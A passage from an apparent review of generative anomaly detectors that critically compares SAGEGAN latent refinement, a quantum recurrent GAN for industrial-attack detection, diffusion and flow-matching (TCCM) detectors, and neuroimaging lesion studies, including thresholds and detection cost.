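In *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection* (Wijayasiri, Bacarreza and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers trained SAGEGAN again on the same programs with ten random seeds. The original design averaged an AUROC of 0.842, with a standard deviation of 0.018. This average is 0.056 below the figure published two months earlier, and below the single results for GANomaly and ECBiGAN in the table. The new study divided the data differently for each seed, and GANomaly and ECBiGAN might also do worse over ten runs. Still, SAGEGAN's lead over them is much less certain than it appears from the table.

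The follow-up's main purpose was to improve the trained detector without changing its weights. Wijayasiri and colleagues start from the encoder's code and take three small steps, whereas AnoGAN starts from a random code and searches for hundreds of steps. Each of the three steps has 47 options. The method can leave the code unchanged, move the vector for one generator stage towards or away from the average for harmless programs, or move the whole code along one of the 16 directions in which harmless programs vary most. A greedy search tries every option and picks the one with the best reconstruction, after penalties for large moves and for ending up far from typical codes. Alternatively, a small network trained by reinforcement learning picks the option directly.

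The effort then counts as evidence. With $s_0$ for the original score, the new one is

$$s_R = s_0 + \gamma_\Delta \Delta + \gamma_p d + \gamma_n n + \gamma_r e$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance the code moved, $d$ its final distance from the codes of harmless programs, $n$ the number of moves and $e$ the final reconstruction error. Suppose two programs end with equally good copies, but one needed no moves and the other three. With a weight $\gamma_n$ of 0.05, the moves alone raise the second program's score by 0.15.

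| Source of the random codes in training | Before refinement | Greedy search | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 512 numbers | 0.842 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Gaussian, 48 numbers | 0.859 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| Photonic quantum processor, 48 numbers | 0.857 | 0.892 | 0.894 |

Refinement raised the mean AUROC by about 0.03 in every row, which is more than the standard deviation between seeds. Shortening the code from 512 numbers to 48 raised it by about half as much and made the detector simpler. The quantum processor made no clear difference to the final result. Its AUROC was 0.003 higher than with Gaussian codes of the same length, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.014 to 0.020.

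It is less clear whether the improvement comes from moving the code. The refined score has four extra terms, and Wijayasiri and colleagues chose their weights from 225 combinations using labelled malware, while the original score kept fixed weights. One of those terms, the distance from typical codes, could be included without moving the code, and a control that did this would show how much the search contributes.

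### Attacks on an industrial plant

GANs can also forecast, as in *Quantum Gated Recurrent GAN with Gaussian Uncertainty for Network Anomaly Detection* (Hammami, Cherkaoui and colleagues, 2025), where a generator learns to predict the next sensor readings of an industrial control system, with a margin of uncertainty for each. Parts of both networks are small quantum circuits, which the researchers mostly simulated on ordinary computers. The test data contain staged cyberattacks. One score measures how far a reading falls outside the predicted margin, another the prediction error, and a third comes from the Wasserstein critic.

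Precision and recall here are based on coverage of whole attacks rather than single moments. Hammami and colleagues define F1 as the harmonic mean of the two, but some of their printed values don't match that definition, so the last column gives recalculated values. The RNN (recurrent neural network) is a forecaster trained without an adversary.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 as printed | F1 recalculated |
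|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Prediction margin only | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Prediction error only | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Critic only | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| First RNN | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Second RNN | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

After recalculation, the lead of Hammami and colleagues' model over the better RNN shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02. Even that lead may not come from a like-for-like comparison, because they copied both RNN results from an earlier paper and tested their own model on two thirds of the usual test set.

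The prediction margin alone performs almost as well as all three scores combined, with a difference of only 0.01. The critic alone is the weakest of the three, as expected from its failure on MNIST. An ordinary forecaster that also predicts a margin might do just as well, but the study did not include one.

### Thresholds without labelled anomalies

The smart-meter study chose its threshold by F1 on labelled windows, and both malware studies used labelled malware to choose theirs. None of these detectors learned its weights from anomalies, but a developer with only normal data could not reproduce their balanced accuracy or F1. Labels can also improve AUROC, even though it needs no threshold. Both malware studies kept the saved version of each network that had the highest AUROC on labelled validation data.

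A developer who has no anomalies to test on can still choose how many false alarms to accept. Ancell and colleagues, for example, accepted false alarms on 5% of normal validation images for their Bayesian network. The developer can't measure the share of anomalies caught until some arrive.

Hammami and colleagues used an adaptive threshold, equal to the average score in a time window around the current moment plus a multiple of the standard deviation in that window. The formula needs no labels, but the researchers derived the window length from the duration of labelled attacks. Because the window is centred on the current moment, the detector has to wait for later readings. During a long attack, high scores also fill the window and raise the threshold, which can hide the rest of the attack.

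### Diffusion models

A diffusion model trained on normal data can also be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The method typically adds noise to an input, uses the model to remove the noise step by step, and measures how much the result differs from the original.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models*, survey detectors based on diffusion models and state that these models train more stably than GANs and avoid mode collapse. If so, the detectors should raise fewer false alarms on normal inputs that a collapsed generator can't produce. But the survey also lists the amount of computation required and the "identity shortcut" as open challenges. In the identity shortcut, the model copies its input, including any anomaly. OCGAN addressed the same fault in autoencoders, so switching from GANs to diffusion models does not remove it.

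Diffusion models also offer a score that GANs lack. They learn the gradient of the log density, which points towards more probable data, and a detector can use its length:

$$A(x) = \|\nabla_x \log p(x)\|_2$$

For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient is $-x$, so the outliers at −10 and 10 both score 10 and the most typical point scores 0. A discriminator, by contrast, can rate one of those outliers as more real than the data. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the score measures how steeply the density changes, not how high it is. If the normal data form two equal clusters at −10 and 10, the gradient at 0 is zero by symmetry, so a point there gets the same score as a perfectly typical one, even though normal data almost never occur there.

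### Flow matching on tables of data

Flow matching learns a velocity for every point and time. Moving samples along these velocities carries them from one distribution to another, for example from random noise to images. Training minimizes a least-squares loss and needs no adversary.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, simplified this idea into a detector for tabular data, called TCCM. Training shows a network $f$ a normal input $x$ and a time $t$ and asks for the vector that leads from $x$ straight to the origin, which is $-x$. The anomaly score is the error at $t = 1$:

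$$S(x) = \|f(x, 1) + x\|_2$$

If the network outputs (−1.8, 0.2) for the input (2, −1), the error is (0.2, −0.8) and the score is 0.82. The error also shows that the score comes mainly from the second column of the table.

TCCM's training objective, like Deep SVDD's, has a perfect solution that is useless for detection. A network that outputs $-x$ for every input has no training error, but it gives every input a score of 0, so it can't detect anomalies. With 256 units per layer, TCCM's network is large enough to do this for tables of up to 128 columns. Li and colleagues prove that anomalies score higher on average in a simple Gaussian setting, but the proof assumes that the network's output is wrong for anomalies, so the support for the method comes from its experimental results.

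Li and colleagues ran 45 detectors on 47 datasets with five seeds each, training only on normal data. None of the four detectors with the best average ranks was a GAN. TCCM came first, with an average rank of 5.7 by AUROC and 5.8 by AUPRC. The next three by both measures were DTE-NonParametric, which is based on diffusion, LUNAR, which uses a graph neural network, and kernel density estimation.

TCCM's own designers ranked it first, but they had less reason to favour any of the runners-up. Kernel density estimation, which came fourth, is a classical technique that adds up small Gaussians, and Goodfellow and colleagues had used it to estimate a GAN's density. It still outranked nearly all the deep networks on ordinary tabular data.

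The ranking is weak evidence of how these methods perform on images. Li and colleagues treated MNIST pixels as table columns, with 1s as normal and 7s as anomalies, and TCCM's AUROC was only 0.76. They included this test to illustrate TCCM's explanations, not to compete with image detectors.

### Brain scans

Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, reviewed 33 studies that used models of healthy anatomy to look for lesions in brain scans. Eleven used diffusion models, four used GANs, and the rest used autoencoders, half of which were variational.

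Many of the studies report the Dice score, which measures how well the marked region $X$ overlaps the true lesion $Y$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

If a lesion covers 100 pixels and the detector marks 120, of which 80 are correct, the Dice score is 160/220, or 0.73. Most Dice scores in the review lie between 0.30 and 0.75, with higher values for large tumours than for small or scattered lesions. AUROC for individual points in the scan ranges from 0.58 to 0.97.

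The ranges for the different kinds of model overlap heavily, and Mahé and colleagues decline to rank them. The studies used different patients and processed the scans differently, and several used the threshold that gave the best Dice score on the test set. The growing number of diffusion studies therefore shows that researchers now prefer to work on diffusion, not that it finds more lesions. Comparisons on the same scans, such as Haghighi and colleagues' test on retinas, are more informative, although the model that beat f-AnoGAN in that test was the researchers' own.

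The clearest independent result for a GAN is still the OpenOOD benchmark for classifiers, where OpenGAN did worse than the softmax baseline.

### Detection time

The cost of a GAN detector depends mostly on whether it has to search:

| Detector | Work for each new input |
|---|---|
| GANomaly | one pass through its encoders and decoder |
| TCCM | one pass through one network |
| SAGEGAN with learned refinement | three choices, with a new copy after each |
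| SAGEGAN with greedy refinement | about 140 trial copies |
| GAN-LSTM for electricity meters | 300 search steps, each with a gradient computation |

For the 30,076 test windows in the smart-meter study, the search takes about nine million steps in total. Orvati Nia and colleagues list this computation as a limitation but give no running times, and *SAGEGAN* leaves scanning speed to future work.

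Newer methods are not always faster. On the largest table in their benchmark, with 299,285 rows and 500 columns, Li and colleagues measured scoring times of 1.5 seconds for TCCM and 48,942 seconds, more than 13 hours, for DTE-NonParametric. Averaged over the large datasets, however, DTE-NonParametric needed 6% of TCCM's training time, so the better choice depends on how many inputs the detector will score. TCCM is faster than AnoGAN, which runs a search for each input, but not necessarily faster than GANs with an encoder, such as GANomaly, which also score an input in a single pass.

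When a GAN detector refines its latent codes, learning which changes to make works better than searching for them greedily. In the malware study, the learned method improved AUROC slightly more than greedy search did and avoided nearly all of the trial copies.
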